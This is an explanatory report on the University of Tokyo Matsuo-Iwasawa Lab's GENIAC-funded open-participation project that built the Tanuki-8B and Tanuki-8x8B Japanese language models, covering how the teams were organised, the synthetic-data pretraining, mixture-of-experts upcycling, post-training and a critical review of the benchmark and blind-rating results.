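# The Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab's Open-Participation Language Model Project under GENIAC

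## The project and how its teams were organised

In 2024 the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab, which studies and teaches deep learning at the University of Tokyo, gathered about 200 course graduates and outside volunteers to build Japanese language models. The Japanese government subsidised the computing through the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC). Seven teams first competed to build a model of moderate size. The winning team then built a larger one, Tanuki-8x8B, which the lab released on 30 August 2024. Team members proposed names of familiar, Japanese-sounding animals and voted for the tanuki, a Japanese raccoon dog.

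A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, usually a word or part of a word, and it writes answers by repeating that prediction. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and developers give a model's size by counting them (a "10B" model has ten billion). In pretraining, a model learns to predict tokens across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers train it further on good answers, or on pairs of better and worse ones, so that it responds usefully to requests. Pretraining takes most of the computing, and a developer can avoid much of that computing by starting from a model that someone else has pretrained. The Tokyo teams instead trained from scratch, starting with random parameter values.

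### GENIAC and its first round

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) leads GENIAC and runs it with NEDO, a public agency that funds research. The programme aims to strengthen Japan's ability to develop foundation models, the large general models on which companies build particular services. METI argued on the programme's home page, *Generative AI Accelerator Challenge*, that this ability may determine how available generative AI is in Japan and how much innovation it leads to. GENIAC supports developers' access to computing, helps with trials of new uses of data, arranges meetings between developers and possible customers, and brings in global technology companies. From March 2024 it let developers from outside the selected organisations join its online community after screening.

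The emphasis on computing came from the government's AI Strategy Council, which concluded in May 2023 that the state's most important task in AI development was to provide computing and data. Matsuo (2024), in *生成AIの動向と日本の展望*, a set of slides on Japan's AI prospects, quoted that conclusion and dated GENIAC's launch to 2 February 2024. Yutaka Matsuo writes as an insider, since he runs the lab with Yusuke Iwasawa and has chaired the council since 2023. In the slides, he describes Japan as having consistently made the best policy moves over the previous year.

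GENIAC's first round had ten developers, eight of them companies: ABEJA, ELYZA, Fujitsu, Kotoba Technologies, Preferred Elements, Sakana AI, Stockmark and Turing. The other two were the University of Tokyo and the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute. The developers joined through two calls for proposals. ELYZA, Kotoba and Fujitsu joined through the second, in February 2024, according to METI's *Event Report* (2024) on a meeting that May.

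Most of the companies had a product in mind. METI's *PLAYER SELECTION*, which introduces the ten, describes Turing as working towards self-driving cars, Kotoba on speech, and Stockmark on a language model for business that makes up fewer facts. Preferred Elements planned a model of 100 billion parameters and a test run at one trillion. The University of Tokyo's proposal was modest in size by comparison, but its workforce was unusual because the lab proposed to recruit people to build its models, many of them its own former students.

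### The lab's starting point

The lab already had a model and a supply of students, both from August 2023. The model, Weblab-10B, had ten billion parameters, and the lab pretrained and then post-trained it for Japanese and English. A catalogue of Japanese models, ecosyste.ms' *日本語LLMまとめ*, lists 600 billion tokens of training text and a licence that forbids commercial use. When the lab announced Weblab-10B, it promised to scale the model up, and it later presented the GENIAC project as building on that experience.

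The students came from a free online course on large language models. About 2,000 people attended its seven lectures. The lab had offered free courses to the public for years. Matsuo's slides show that total enrolment across all the lab's courses rose from 5,659 in the 2022 financial year to 12,480 in 2023.

The language model course ended in a contest with three kinds of task, according to one participant's notes, *Matsuo Lab LLM Summer School Competition*. The five-choice quiz and the long summaries had automatic scoring and public leaderboards. The third task was to generate free-form text, and the top finishers judged one another's output. Participants swapped questions and findings on Slack during the contest, and the writer felt that this multiplied the value of their own trial and error. The lab had therefore tried combining competition with open discussion on a small scale before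 it had any GENIAC computing to share out.

### Recruitment and the two phases

NEDO counts 700 graduates of the course, roughly a third of those who attended. Its one-page summary of results, *多様な日本語能力の向上を目指した公開型の基盤モデル開発・事業成果概要*, describes the project as forming about 200 of these graduates into seven teams. The Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory's August 2024 announcement of Tanuki-8x8B describes the developers as course graduates and volunteers from a public call, including company employees, researchers and students. METI's introduction also mentions outside volunteers, so NEDO's description is probably a simplification.

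The lab held a kick-off meeting on 2 March 2024, according to an announcement that survives in extracts on Hatena Bookmark, a Japanese link-sharing site. NEDO gives the project's dates as April to August.

In Phase 1 the teams competed, each building its own model in the ten-billion-parameter class. METI had described their task as finding practical and efficient choices of model structure and hyperparameters (the settings that developers fix before training starts). A contest suits this task because nobody can be sure in advance which design will train well, and seven smaller attempts give some guidance before anyone commits computing power to a large model. In Phase 2 the winning team copied its model eight times and trained the copies further as parts of a single larger model.

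Phase 1 seems to have taken up about the first half of the period. From 11 June, the teams presented their Phase 1 work in a weekly online series for the lab's language model community. Matsuo Lab's programme for the series lists five of them: Business, Tengen Toppa, Kuma, JINIAC and 甲. The last of these talks took place on 23 July, when Phase 2 was presumably well under way.

Indirect evidence makes it fairly safe to say that Kan Hatakeyama's team won. Hatakeyama, then an assistant professor of materials science at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, presented the larger Tanuki model at GENIAC's final session in September. On Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, the account hatakeyama-llm-team had a page for the smaller model, *Tanuki-8B*, by 12 June. The account Team-Hatakeyama-Phase2 has a compressed copy of the larger one, *Tanuki-8x8B-dpo-v1.0-AWQ*. It is unclear whether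 Hatakeyama's team was one of the five above under another name.

It is harder to establish how the team won. METI had planned to promote the "best-performing team" and NEDO refers to the most outstanding one, but neither explains how performance was measured. The lab's announcement of Tanuki doesn't either. All three also omit how much computing each team received and how members divided the work within a team. The recordings of the teams' talks are more likely to include these details. METI did report the scale of computing for some of the companies. Stockmark, for instance, trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 nodes, or linked servers, of a cloud service.

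Not knowing how the organisers picked the winner makes the result harder to judge. If they used a test of Japanese conversation, they selected for the quality the lab later advertised most, whereas if they tested general knowledge, Tanuki's skill in conversation owes more to the team's later work.

### Plans, results and headcounts

In its introduction, METI promised eight teams in Phase 1 and a 50-billion-parameter model in Phase 2, but NEDO and the lab reported seven teams and 47 billion parameters. The difference in size is trivial, since 50 billion was a round target. The 47 billion figure comes from making eight copies of some parts of the smaller model and sharing the rest. That smaller model had 7.5 billion parameters, although it was nominally in the 10-billion class.

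The missing team is not explained. A diagram in NEDO's summary refers to the release of "all eight models", which could be left over from the original plan or mean the seven Phase 1 models plus the final one. The second reading fits the rest of the page better.

Sources also differ on the number of people involved. NEDO gives about 200, while the lab's project page, as preserved on Hatena Bookmark, gave about 250. At the September session covered in METI's *Event Report* (2024), Ryuichi Kawasaki of the lab spoke of a team of 229, a wider development community of over 3,000 and about four months of work. The team figures need not conflict, since people join and leave volunteer projects and the organisers may have counted at different dates. The 3,000 should be counted separately because joining a community need not involve building anything.

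Documents like these, produced by organisations that must account for public money, are good evidence of a project's design and of what its organisers promised, but weak evidence of who did the work. A headcount treats someone who ran the training for four months the same as someone who left after the kick-off. The lab credits the larger Phase 2 model to the winning team alone, which had some 30 to 35 members if the seven teams were of similar size. Members of the other six may have helped, but the lab's announcement does not mention it. If they did not, most of the project's 200 or so developers each helped build one smaller model and did not work on the larger one that made the news.

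The project's primary goal was to foster expertise within Japan, according to *Development of a Large Language Model Emphasizing Japanese Dialogue and Text Generation* (Nishizawa, Hatakeyama and colleagues, 2025), and a headcount does not show how much participants learned. The affiliations of the paper's twelve authors give a small sample of the people involved. The accompanying slides, *日本語での対話・作文性能に力点を置いた大規模言語モデルの開発* (Nishizawa, Hatakeyama and colleagues, 2025), place the lead author at the electronics group Panasonic and another author at the car-parts maker Denso. Others belong to a graduate school of information security and to a data science study group that spans several industries. The slides also acknowledge many more developers, with a full list on the project's website.

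### What "open" meant

The developers called their format "publicly recruited and open", which meant in part that people could join without holding a post at the university. The lab did not publish the number of applicants or its criteria for accepting them, so it is unclear how selective it was. The course graduates, at least, already had technical training.

The second was publication. According to NEDO's summary, the project committed to releasing its models, training code, datasets and development process to raise technical standards across the country. The lab released both Tanuki models under the Apache License 2.0, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the work and is less restrictive than the terms on Weblab-10B. It also released the models and code of every Phase 1 team, including those that lost. Members wrote up their methods on Zenn, a Japanese site for programmers, and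 made videos on how to set up the computing environment and run the code.

Some of these notes described failures. In *TanukiモデルのAWQ、GPTQ、GGUF量子化について*, Arata explained how to compress the two models to run on smaller machines, listed the unsolved problems and asked readers for solutions. In June the team's Hugging Face page for the smaller model was still empty, with a note that release would follow NEDO's approval. The models were therefore open only once the work was done and NEDO, the project's funder, had agreed. NEDO (2026) has since used the same phrase, "open foundation model development", for a student contest in its GENIAC-PRIZE series.

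LLM-jp, a research community led by NII, was in the same GENIAC round but organised participation differently. It started in May 2023 as a study group of about 30 language researchers and had more than 1,000 members by April 2024. Anyone who shares its aims may join, but under its rules a university lab or company team enters as a group, with one representative who answers for its members. The Tokyo project recruited individuals and then sorted them into teams.

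LLM-jp divides its work among standing groups for text collection, model building, evaluation, safety and other tasks, and lists professors from Waseda, Tohoku, Nagoya and other universities alongside them (LLM-jp, 2025). In April 2024 it began building a single model of 172 billion parameters with GENIAC's computing. Its members can therefore specialise in one part of the process for years, whereas a Phase 1 team in Tokyo had to complete the whole process in a couple of months, on a smaller model. The Tokyo arrangement seems better at preparing people to build a model from start to finish, while LLM-jp's seems better for producing a model at the largest scale.

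LLM-jp also disclosed more than the Tokyo project. Its policy is to keep discussions and failures open as well as results, and when NII released a preview of the 172-billion-parameter model, it described the model as the world's largest to be fully open, including its training data. The preview had completed only about a third of its planned training, and NII intended to continue after the GENIAC computing ran out, whereas the Tokyo project had a fixed end in August. There was some exchange between the two projects. Tanuki's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, followed an LLM-jp design, and Hatakeyama later gave a talk on Tanuki to LLM-jp's members.

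## How the Tanuki models were trained

The fullest account of Tanuki's training comes from the people who did it. In the slides for their 2025 conference talk, Nishizawa and colleagues give these specifications:

| | Tanuki-8B | Tanuki-8x8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.5 billion | 47 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 7.5 billion | 13 billion |
| Layers | 32 | 32 |
| Hidden size | 4,096 | 4,096 |
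| Feed-forward size | 14,336 | 14,336 |
| Experts | none | 8 |
| Batch size | 1,536 or 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Training tokens | 1.3 trillion | 1.7 trillion |

Both models are transformers, the standard design for language models. They represent each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, a length called the hidden size, and pass the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward block expands the list to 14,336 numbers, transforms them and shrinks the list back to 4,096.

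In June 2024, hatakeyama-llm-team described the smaller model's architecture as similar to that of Llama 3 8B, from the American company Meta. The training text was Japanese and English in a ratio of about 3:2. The team ran the training with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for spreading training across many processors.

### Two figures that need checking

The slides give Tanuki's vocabulary, the number of different tokens it can read and write, as 6,500. This is almost certainly a misprint for about 65,000. A model like Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 parameters to read each token and another 4,096 to write it. If Tanuki-8B's attention blocks also follow Llama's, its 32 layers hold about 7.0 billion parameters. A vocabulary of 6,500 would add only 0.05 billion, but 65,000 would add 0.53 billion and bring the total to the 7.5 billion in the table. A vocabulary of 6,500 would also be small for Japanese,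 which has more than 2,000 characters in general use.

The larger model started as copies of Tanuki-8B, which had already been trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. Nishizawa and colleagues do not specify whether the larger model's total of 1.7 trillion includes those tokens, but the total probably does. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the parameters used for each. Another 1.7 trillion tokens would have taken about 2.3 times as much compute as all of Tanuki-8B's pretraining, and the team had only the summer left. Another 0.4 trillion would have taken about half as much as that pretraining.

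The difference of 0.4 trillion may still differ slightly from the amount of the larger model's own training. Arata, the team member who compressed the models, distinguishes the Phase 2 models from an earlier Phase 1 model with the same tokeniser. The released Tanuki-8B may therefore have had some training that the copied version did not.

The slides also list 220 billion tokens of synthetic data (text written by other language models), which is 13% of 1.7 trillion. If all of it went into the smaller model, it made up 17% of that model's pretraining text.

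### Rewriting text into questions and answers

When the project began in April 2024, Nishizawa and colleagues considered conversation and writing to be weak points of Japanese-built models. They hypothesised that web text presents facts in a form unlike the questions users ask. In their example, an encyclopedia article on Panasonic lists the company's headquarters, products, sales ranking and slogan in long, formal sentences, but a user is more likely to ask who founded it or how to pitch a product to it. A model trained only to continue articles has had little training in recalling facts in response to such questions. The team also cited an estimate that a model needs about 1,000 different texts on a subject to memorise it, and most subjects have far fewer in Japanese.

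To address this, the team had existing models rewrite each human-written text in many forms and added the results in the later part of pretraining. The slides list five models: Calm3-22B from the Japanese company CyberAgent, Microsoft's Phi-3 and two versions of its WizardLM2, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B. One prompt asked for questions and answers, and others asked for an essay, a news article, a report, a story, a summary, a letter, a review, an interview or a set of instructions. Every prompt included instructions to keep all the information, write in Japanese and leave out headings.

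The models did not always follow instructions. In one sample from the slides, about a book on the founders of Panasonic and Sanyo, the question-and-answer version has several headings and ends with a full English translation of itself. It also gives a reading time of about four hours for the book, which the model very likely made up.

The team also found that a model asked for random answers kept producing similar ones, so they gave it a persona, an idea from a 2024 collection called Persona-Hub. Each request combined an occupation, such as nurse or civil servant, with a personality trait, such as curiosity or patience, and a task. For example, 50 occupations and 40 traits would give 2,000 personas for every task. Nishizawa and colleagues report that this made the output more varied, although they give no measure of variety.

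Four sample dialogues, all reasoning exercises, give some idea of the data's quality. One correctly calculates that a factory making 60 parts a day makes 420 in a week. In another, shop B sells one more apple than bananas, but the answer uses the irrelevant number of bananas from shop C and concludes that shop B sells six apples. A third describes a pupil who came late today and on time yesterday, and concludes that the pupil is probably always late. Four samples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that this data was better suited to teaching the form of a helpful answer than sound reasoning.

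### What happened to the scores

To track the effect of the synthetic data, the team tested checkpoints (saved versions of the model) up to about 1.2 trillion tokens into pretraining. They used Japanese MT-Bench, a test of conversation and writing in which a language model grades the answers out of 10. Nishizawa and colleagues report that scores rose markedly after the team added the synthetic data, and conclude that question-and-answer text in pretraining improves conversation.

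They do not report a comparison run in which the same model continued training on ordinary text for the same number of tokens, so the curve cannot show whether the change in data raised the scores. The later checkpoints had more training overall, and developers often lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) towards the end of pretraining, which tends to raise scores regardless of the data.

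The training data for the "before" part of the curve also included model-written text. The team's list of earlier sources is mostly human writing, such as web pages, parliamentary records, court judgments, medical papers and cleaned-up Twitter posts. But it includes OpenMathInstruct, a set of maths solutions that Nvidia generated with a language model, and AutoWikiQA, a question-and-answer set whose name suggests it was generated automatically from Wikipedia.

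A model fresh from ordinary pretraining can also score badly on the test even when it has learned the answers, because it often responds to a question by continuing the text, perhaps with more questions. Fine-tuning normally corrects this, so some of the rise may be an improvement that the model would have gained a few weeks later anyway. The synthetic data probably caused much of the rise, since it closely resembled what the test requires, but it is unknown how much of the benefit remained in the finished model.

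Later Japanese work lends the hypothesis some support. In *新聞記事からつくる 時事と社会に強い日本語 LLM*, Hattori, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) further trained an existing model on newspaper articles alone and found too little benefit, which they attributed to a shortage of text and variety. When they added synthetic text based on the same articles, the model's Japanese improved, mainly in areas related to the news. In *合成データと能動学習を用いた大規模言語モデルへの効率的な知識定着*, Kadoya and Kawagoshi (2025) compared simple paraphrases with more varied synthetic text built around facts. With the varied text, the model needed 69% fewer rounds of training to absorb the knowledge. Both experiments added knowledge to existing models, so they support the case for variety more than the claim about conversation.

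Changing the data late in pretraining has since become common and is now called mid-training. In a November 2025 talk, *大規模言語モデルの事前学習と中間学習*, Suzuki (2025) traced it to developers' trial and error in the last stretch of pretraining. Developers typically switch to higher-quality text, or to text for the tasks they want to improve, and may also change the learning rate. NII used about 1.26 trillion tokens this way for its LLM-jp-4 models, roughly a tenth of their training. The Tanuki team used a similar share, 13%, of a much smaller total.

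### Turning one model into eight experts

Tanuki-8x8B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have many more parameters without using them all on every token.

The team made theirs by upcycling, which means building the mixture out of an ordinary model that has already been trained. They copied only some parts of Tanuki-8B, since eight complete copies would have had 60 billion parameters. The procedure went as follows:

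1. In each of the 32 layers, the team copied the feed-forward block eight times.
2. They kept a single copy of everything else, including the attention blocks and the vocabulary, for all the experts to share.
3. They added a new router to each layer, which gives every expert a score for each token.
4. They resumed pretraining. The eight copies began identical, but because the router sent them different tokens, they received different adjustments and grew apart.

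The parameter counts can be calculated from the table. A feed-forward block in this design has three matrices, two that expand the list of numbers and one that shrinks it, each with 4,096 × 14,336 parameters.

- Feed-forward parameters in Tanuki-8B: 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 × 32 = 5.6 billion
- Everything else: 7.5 − 5.6 = 1.9 billion
- All of Tanuki-8x8B: (8 × 5.6) + 1.9 = 47 billion
- With two experts per token: (2 × 5.6) + 1.9 = 13 billion

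The routers add only about a million parameters in total. The last line also confirms that the model uses two experts for each token. The router code that Arata reproduces selects the highest-scoring experts, but a separate setting determines how many. The model would use 7.5 billion parameters with one expert and nearly 19 billion with three, so only two experts fit the published figure of 13 billion.

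Arata describes the result as almost identical in structure to Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral. The one change is that Tanuki's router takes the eight scores for a token, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation before turning them into weights. This keeps the spread of the scores constant. It affects how much weight each chosen expert gets, but not the ranking of the experts within a layer. The change is three lines of code, but when Arata ran the model as if it were an ordinary Mixtral, its Japanese MT-Bench score fell by about half a point.

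In one user's speed test, *Investigating MoE Behavior with Tanuki*, Tanuki-8x8B produced 5.1 tokens a second on a home computer's main processor, not far behind Tanuki-8B's 6.8. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model that uses all its parameters every time, produced 1.5. The comparison is rough because the user had compressed each model by a different amount. The design reduces calculation but not memory use, because the computer must still hold all eight experts. The compressed Tanuki-8x8B took up 28 gigabytes, too much for the user's graphics card, while Tanuki-8B fitted on the card and ran at 37.5 tokens a second.

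### Why the team chose upcycling

The alternative to upcycling was to train a mixture of experts from random values. Nishizawa and colleagues compare the two options on training efficiency and risk. Upcycling has clear advantages on both. An upcycled model starts with what its parent has learned, and if the new training had failed, the team would still have had the parent, whereas a failed run from random values would have left them with nothing to release in August.

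ABEJA, another developer in the same GENIAC round, ran into such problems even though it started with a finished mixture of experts. It trained Mixtral 8x7B further on a dataset of 450 billion tokens. Nakanishi (2024), in *Megatron-LMとGKEで作るMixtral 8x7Bの継続事前学習*, recalled that the company had no example to follow for its settings and struggled with runs in which the calculations stopped producing valid numbers.

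Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, found that an upcycled model gains at first but then learns more slowly than one trained from scratch, and ends up worse in the long run. They addressed this by resetting some of the copied parameters to random values. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that ordinary models trained for a very long time are harder to upcycle. Tanuki-8B is probably one of these, since it had about 170 training tokens per parameter, and a common rule of thumb puts the most compute-efficient amount at around 20.

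For this project, though, upcycling still looks like the right choice. The team had a fixed end date and probably only about 0.4 trillion tokens of further training, so the early gain mattered more than the long run. In November 2024 SB Intuitions (2024), a developer with more resources, released Sarashina2-8x70B, which it had also upcycled from its own 70-billion-parameter model. The Tanuki team call their upcycling a success, but they never trained an equivalent model from scratch, so they cannot say how much it saved.

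### Post-training

Post-training had two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the team trained both models for one pass over the same 140,078 example requests, each paired with a good answer. After some trial and error, the team decided to use only synthetic data for post-training.

The team then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. To make each pair, the team raised the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, until it gave two suitably different answers to the same question. Another language model then judged which answer was better or declared a tie. The team prompted this second model to consider usefulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and to ignore the order and length of the answers.

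In one example from the slides, both answers to a word problem about museum visitors reach the correct figure of 10. One contains a misreading of "twice as many" as three times as many that is later corrected, and the judge prefers the other. In a second example, both answers correctly multiply 10 datasets by 3 algorithms, and the judge calls a tie. A tie provides no preference to learn from, so the team presumably dropped such pairs. The team ended up with 30,295 pairs for Tanuki-8B and 30,078 for Tanuki-8x8B.

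For each pair, DPO lowers this quantity:

−log σ(β × (r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ belongs to the better answer and r₂ to the worse one. Each is the logarithm of the probability that the model now gives the answer divided by the probability it gave before DPO began. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training therefore makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. A smaller β keeps this effect strong for longer, which lets the model move further from where it started. The team used 0.01 for Tanuki-8B and 0.1 for Tanuki-8x8B, so they kept the larger model closer to its fine-tuned state. They adjusted all of Tanuki-8B's parameters, but for Tanuki-8x8B they used LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources and trains only a small set of added parameters.

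Nishizawa and colleagues suggest that the synthetic data in pretraining may have helped here too. The model had already been trained on a good deal of similar text before fine-tuning began, so the new examples differed less from its earlier training data. They did not test this explanation.

### How far "from scratch" holds

In the University of Tokyo's August 2024 press release, *GENIAC プロジェクトにおいて、大規模言語モデル「Tanuki-8×8B」を開発・公開*, the lab describes Tanuki as built fully from scratch. This is correct in the usual sense of the phrase. Tanuki-8B started from random parameters, and Tanuki-8x8B started from parameters copied from a model the team had trained themselves. ABEJA, by contrast, started from parameters that Mistral had trained.

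The phrase does not cover the design, which came from Llama and Mixtral, or the training text. Other developers' models wrote about 13% of the pretraining text and all of the post-training text. The true pretraining share is a little higher if that figure leaves out the model-written material in the earlier sources. Four of the five models that the slides list for rewriting text came from American companies. Tanuki learned from the other models' output, including their style of answering and presumably some of their mistakes, but did not use any of their parameters.

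This reliance is heaviest in conversation, the ability the team cared about most. The team achieved the project's goal of learning to run every stage of training, but it could not have made this model without stronger models to generate its training data. Other Japanese developers work similarly. In early 2025, NII had existing models write Japanese training text under several sets of rules. Like the Tanuki team, NII describes its LLM-jp-4 as trained from scratch, and it generated that model's fine-tuning data from about 1.3 million instructions.

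## How Tanuki scored in automated tests and blind human comparisons

The lab evaluated both Tanuki models in August 2024. It ran automated tests, and it asked people to choose between answers without knowing which models had written them. In their 2025 slides, Nishizawa and colleagues give these results for 13 models:

| Model | Blind rating | Win rate | Matches | Japanese MT-Bench | Nejumi 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
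| GPT-4o | 1178 | 57% | 297 | 8.6 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1173 | 56% | 272 | 8.7 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1128 | 50% | 208 | 7.9 | 0.73 |
| Tanuki-8x8B | 1099 | 41% | 382 | 7.1 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1086 | 41% | 303 | 8.3 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1070 | 41% | 318 | 7.6 | 0.70 |
| Calm3-22B | 1067 | 36% | 392 | 6.9 | 0.65 |
| PLaMo-100B | 1002 | 29% | 297 | – | – |
| Tanuki-8B | 1000 | 28% | 379 | 6.6 | 0.52 |
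| Karakuri 8x7B | 948 | 21% | 329 | 5.8 | 0.60 |
| ELYZA-JP-8B | 945 | 17% | 282 | 6.1 | 0.62 |
| Swallow-70B | 906 | 16% | 348 | 6.2 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 893 | 17% | 291 | 6.8 | 0.58 |

OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes the Gemini models. The other seven are Japanese, although the ELYZA and Swallow models are based on Meta's Llama 3.

### Automated tests

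Nejumi LLM Leaderboard 3 combines tests of knowledge, conversation, truthfulness, social bias and toxic language into a total between 0 and 1. Simple programs mark some answers and GPT-4 marks others. Tanuki-8x8B scored 0.57, which the Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory described as comparable to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.58. The comparison is fair, but all four models from other Japanese developers with a total in the table scored higher than both, including ELYZA's, which has only eight billion parameters. Tanuki-8B had the lowest total in the table.

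The team cared more about Japanese MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories: writing, roleplay, humanities, science and technology, extracting information, reasoning, maths and coding. Tanuki-8x8B scored 7.1, the highest of any Japanese model in the table. Tanuki-8B also beat Swallow-70B, which is about nine times its size.

The lab warned that the same model's score varies by 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs of the test, which changes the models' order. Tanuki-8x8B's lead of 0.2 over Calm3-22B is therefore within this variation, and its lead of 0.3 over GPT-3.5 Turbo is only just outside it. In its announcement, the lab gave all three models a score of about 7. The lab tested its own models and took the scores of existing models from the leaderboard's site on 13 August.

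NEDO reports that the larger model scored 76 on JGLUE, an older set of Japanese comprehension tasks with short answers. The tasks include answering multiple-choice common-sense questions, finding an answer in a passage, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. NEDO says the model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, but gives neither GPT-3.5 Turbo's score nor the test settings.

### Outside checks

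In *The model did not achieve the mtbench score as claimed*, Hugging Face user minhhien0811 reported being unable to reproduce Tanuki-8B's Japanese MT-Bench score. Tanuki-8B scored well below the ELYZA and Swallow models whether GPT-4 or GPT-4o was the grader. It also averaged 63 on eight JGLUE tasks, while the other Japanese-capable models the user tested had all reached 70.

The developers blamed the testing software. They had trained Tanuki with a marker at the end of each conversation turn, and older versions of the software left it out, which lowered the score by about one point. A separate bug gave −1 to two or three of the 160 answers when the grader failed to return a mark. Three such errors would lower an average of 7 by 0.15. The user replied that the conversation format was up to date and the same for all the models, and the two sides never settled the matter. If the developers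 are right, the published score is sound, but anyone who gets the format slightly wrong will get noticeably worse answers from the model.

Tanuki's developers called the low JGLUE result "in a sense, an intentional behavior", because chatbot users seldom need the short answers that JGLUE tests. They had built Tanuki for the kind of task in MT-Bench. A settings file in the same discussion shows that the team ran MT-Bench on a numbered DPO trial, so they were probably using its scores to choose between versions. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to make the final score a little too high.

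The best independent check suggests that any such effect was small. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (Tsutsumi and Jinnai, 2025) reports Japanese MT-Bench scores of 6.96 for Tanuki-8x8B and 6.40 for Tanuki-8B. Both are slightly below the developers' figures, by about as much as scores vary between repeated runs. Jinnai works for CyberAgent, which makes the rival Calm3-22B.

Tanuki did less well on their main test, which had 809 four-option multiple-choice questions about yokai, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folktales. Tanuki-8x8B answered 48% correctly and Tanuki-8B 22%, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the best-scoring Japanese models were strong English-centred models that their developers had trained further on Japanese.

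Featherless AI's *Tanuki-8B-dpo-v1.0 Overview*, a page from a company that hosts models, lists a higher overall score of 7.24 for the smaller model, with 9.1 for humanities, 9.05 for writing and 8.75 for roleplay. The other five categories must then have averaged about 6.2, so the model was much better at composing text than at tasks such as maths and coding.

### The blind comparisons

The lab argued that automated tests can miss how a model feels to use, because they involve no real conversation and no human feedback. It therefore set up its own version of the Chatbot Arena website, where raters entered a question, saw answers from two randomly chosen models and judged which was better. From 19 to 24 August, the lab collected over 2,000 comparisons from the development team and members of its language model community.

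It turned these judgments into Bradley-Terry ratings, which estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses while allowing for the strength of its opponents. Only the gaps between ratings matter, and the lab fixed Tanuki-8B at 1000 as a reference point. On the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

GPT-4o's rating is 79 points above Tanuki-8x8B's. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−79/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.63) = 0.61, so GPT-4o should win about 61% of the matches between them that have a winner. Tanuki-8x8B is rated 13 points above GPT-4o-mini, so it should win only about 52% of such matches against that model.

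Nishizawa and colleagues do not state which scale they used, but the win rates fit this one. The wins in the table add up to only about 1,390 out of 2,050 comparisons, which implies that about a third had no winner. Tanuki-8x8B won 41% of its matches, but it did not lose all of the other 59%. Chatbot Arena lets raters call a tie or reject both answers. *LLMのイロレーティング2*, a post on rating language models, objects to a common way of calculating ratings that counts either outcome as half a win for each model, which gives two bad answers the same effect as two equally good ones.

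The test had too few matches to reliably rank models with similar win rates. Tanuki-8x8B won 41% of its 382 matches, which gives a standard error of the square root of 0.41 × 0.59 / 382, or about 2.5 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini has the same win rate and a slightly larger standard error, so Tanuki-8x8B's lead over it is not established. Its five-point lead over Calm3-22B, which generated some of Tanuki's training data, is not established either, because the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points. Its 24-point lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo is far too large to be due to chance.

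In its announcement, the lab placed Tanuki-8x8B behind GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and in the same range as GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Calm3-22B.

Nishizawa and colleagues caution that developers took part as raters and that the sample was too small for a proper statistical evaluation. A larger sample would not fix the first problem. The researchers describe a first round of 1,800 ratings, mainly by team members, and a second of about 500 on a trial public version from October to December. The matches in the table total about 2,050, which is closer to the lab's August count than to the two rounds combined. The table therefore probably leaves out the later public ratings, which would have been more independent.

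The questions also came from a particular group of people. In one example from the slides, a rater asks why "chmod 777", a command that lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file, is "lucky seven". One model's answer explains the origin of the joke as if it were a real nickname. The other answer starts in English and mixes up the codes for reading and running a file. Neither answer is right, and the rater could easily have chosen between them based only on the language they were written in.

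### Why people rated GPT-3.5 Turbo so low

Tanuki-8x8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored nearly the same in the automated tests, but Tanuki was 206 points ahead in the blind human ratings. With that lead, Tanuki should win about 77% of comparisons between the two.

The rank correlation between Nejumi totals and blind ratings is 0.92 when the two Tanuki models are left out, where 1 means the two orders are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. PLaMo-100B is also excluded because it has no Nejumi total. Among the remaining models, GPT-3.5 Turbo is last on both measures. Adding the Tanuki models lowers the correlation to 0.66, as people liked them far more than their Nejumi totals would predict. The largest gap between Japanese MT-Bench and the blind ratings is for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which came eighth of the twelve models with a benchmark score but last in the blind ratings.

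The lab attributes this to style. It found that foreign models tended to give stiff, formal replies, while Tanuki was good at empathetic, considerate ones in natural Japanese. A model used as a grader may give little credit for this. In *llm-jp-judge*, Nakayama, Kodama and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's marks with human marks for ten models' answers to 101 questions. The correlation was 0.94 for overall quality but only 0.48 for fluency. When they used the same grader on nine models, it gave all of them between 4.82 and 5 out of 5 for fluency, so the most fluent model could gain little advantage.

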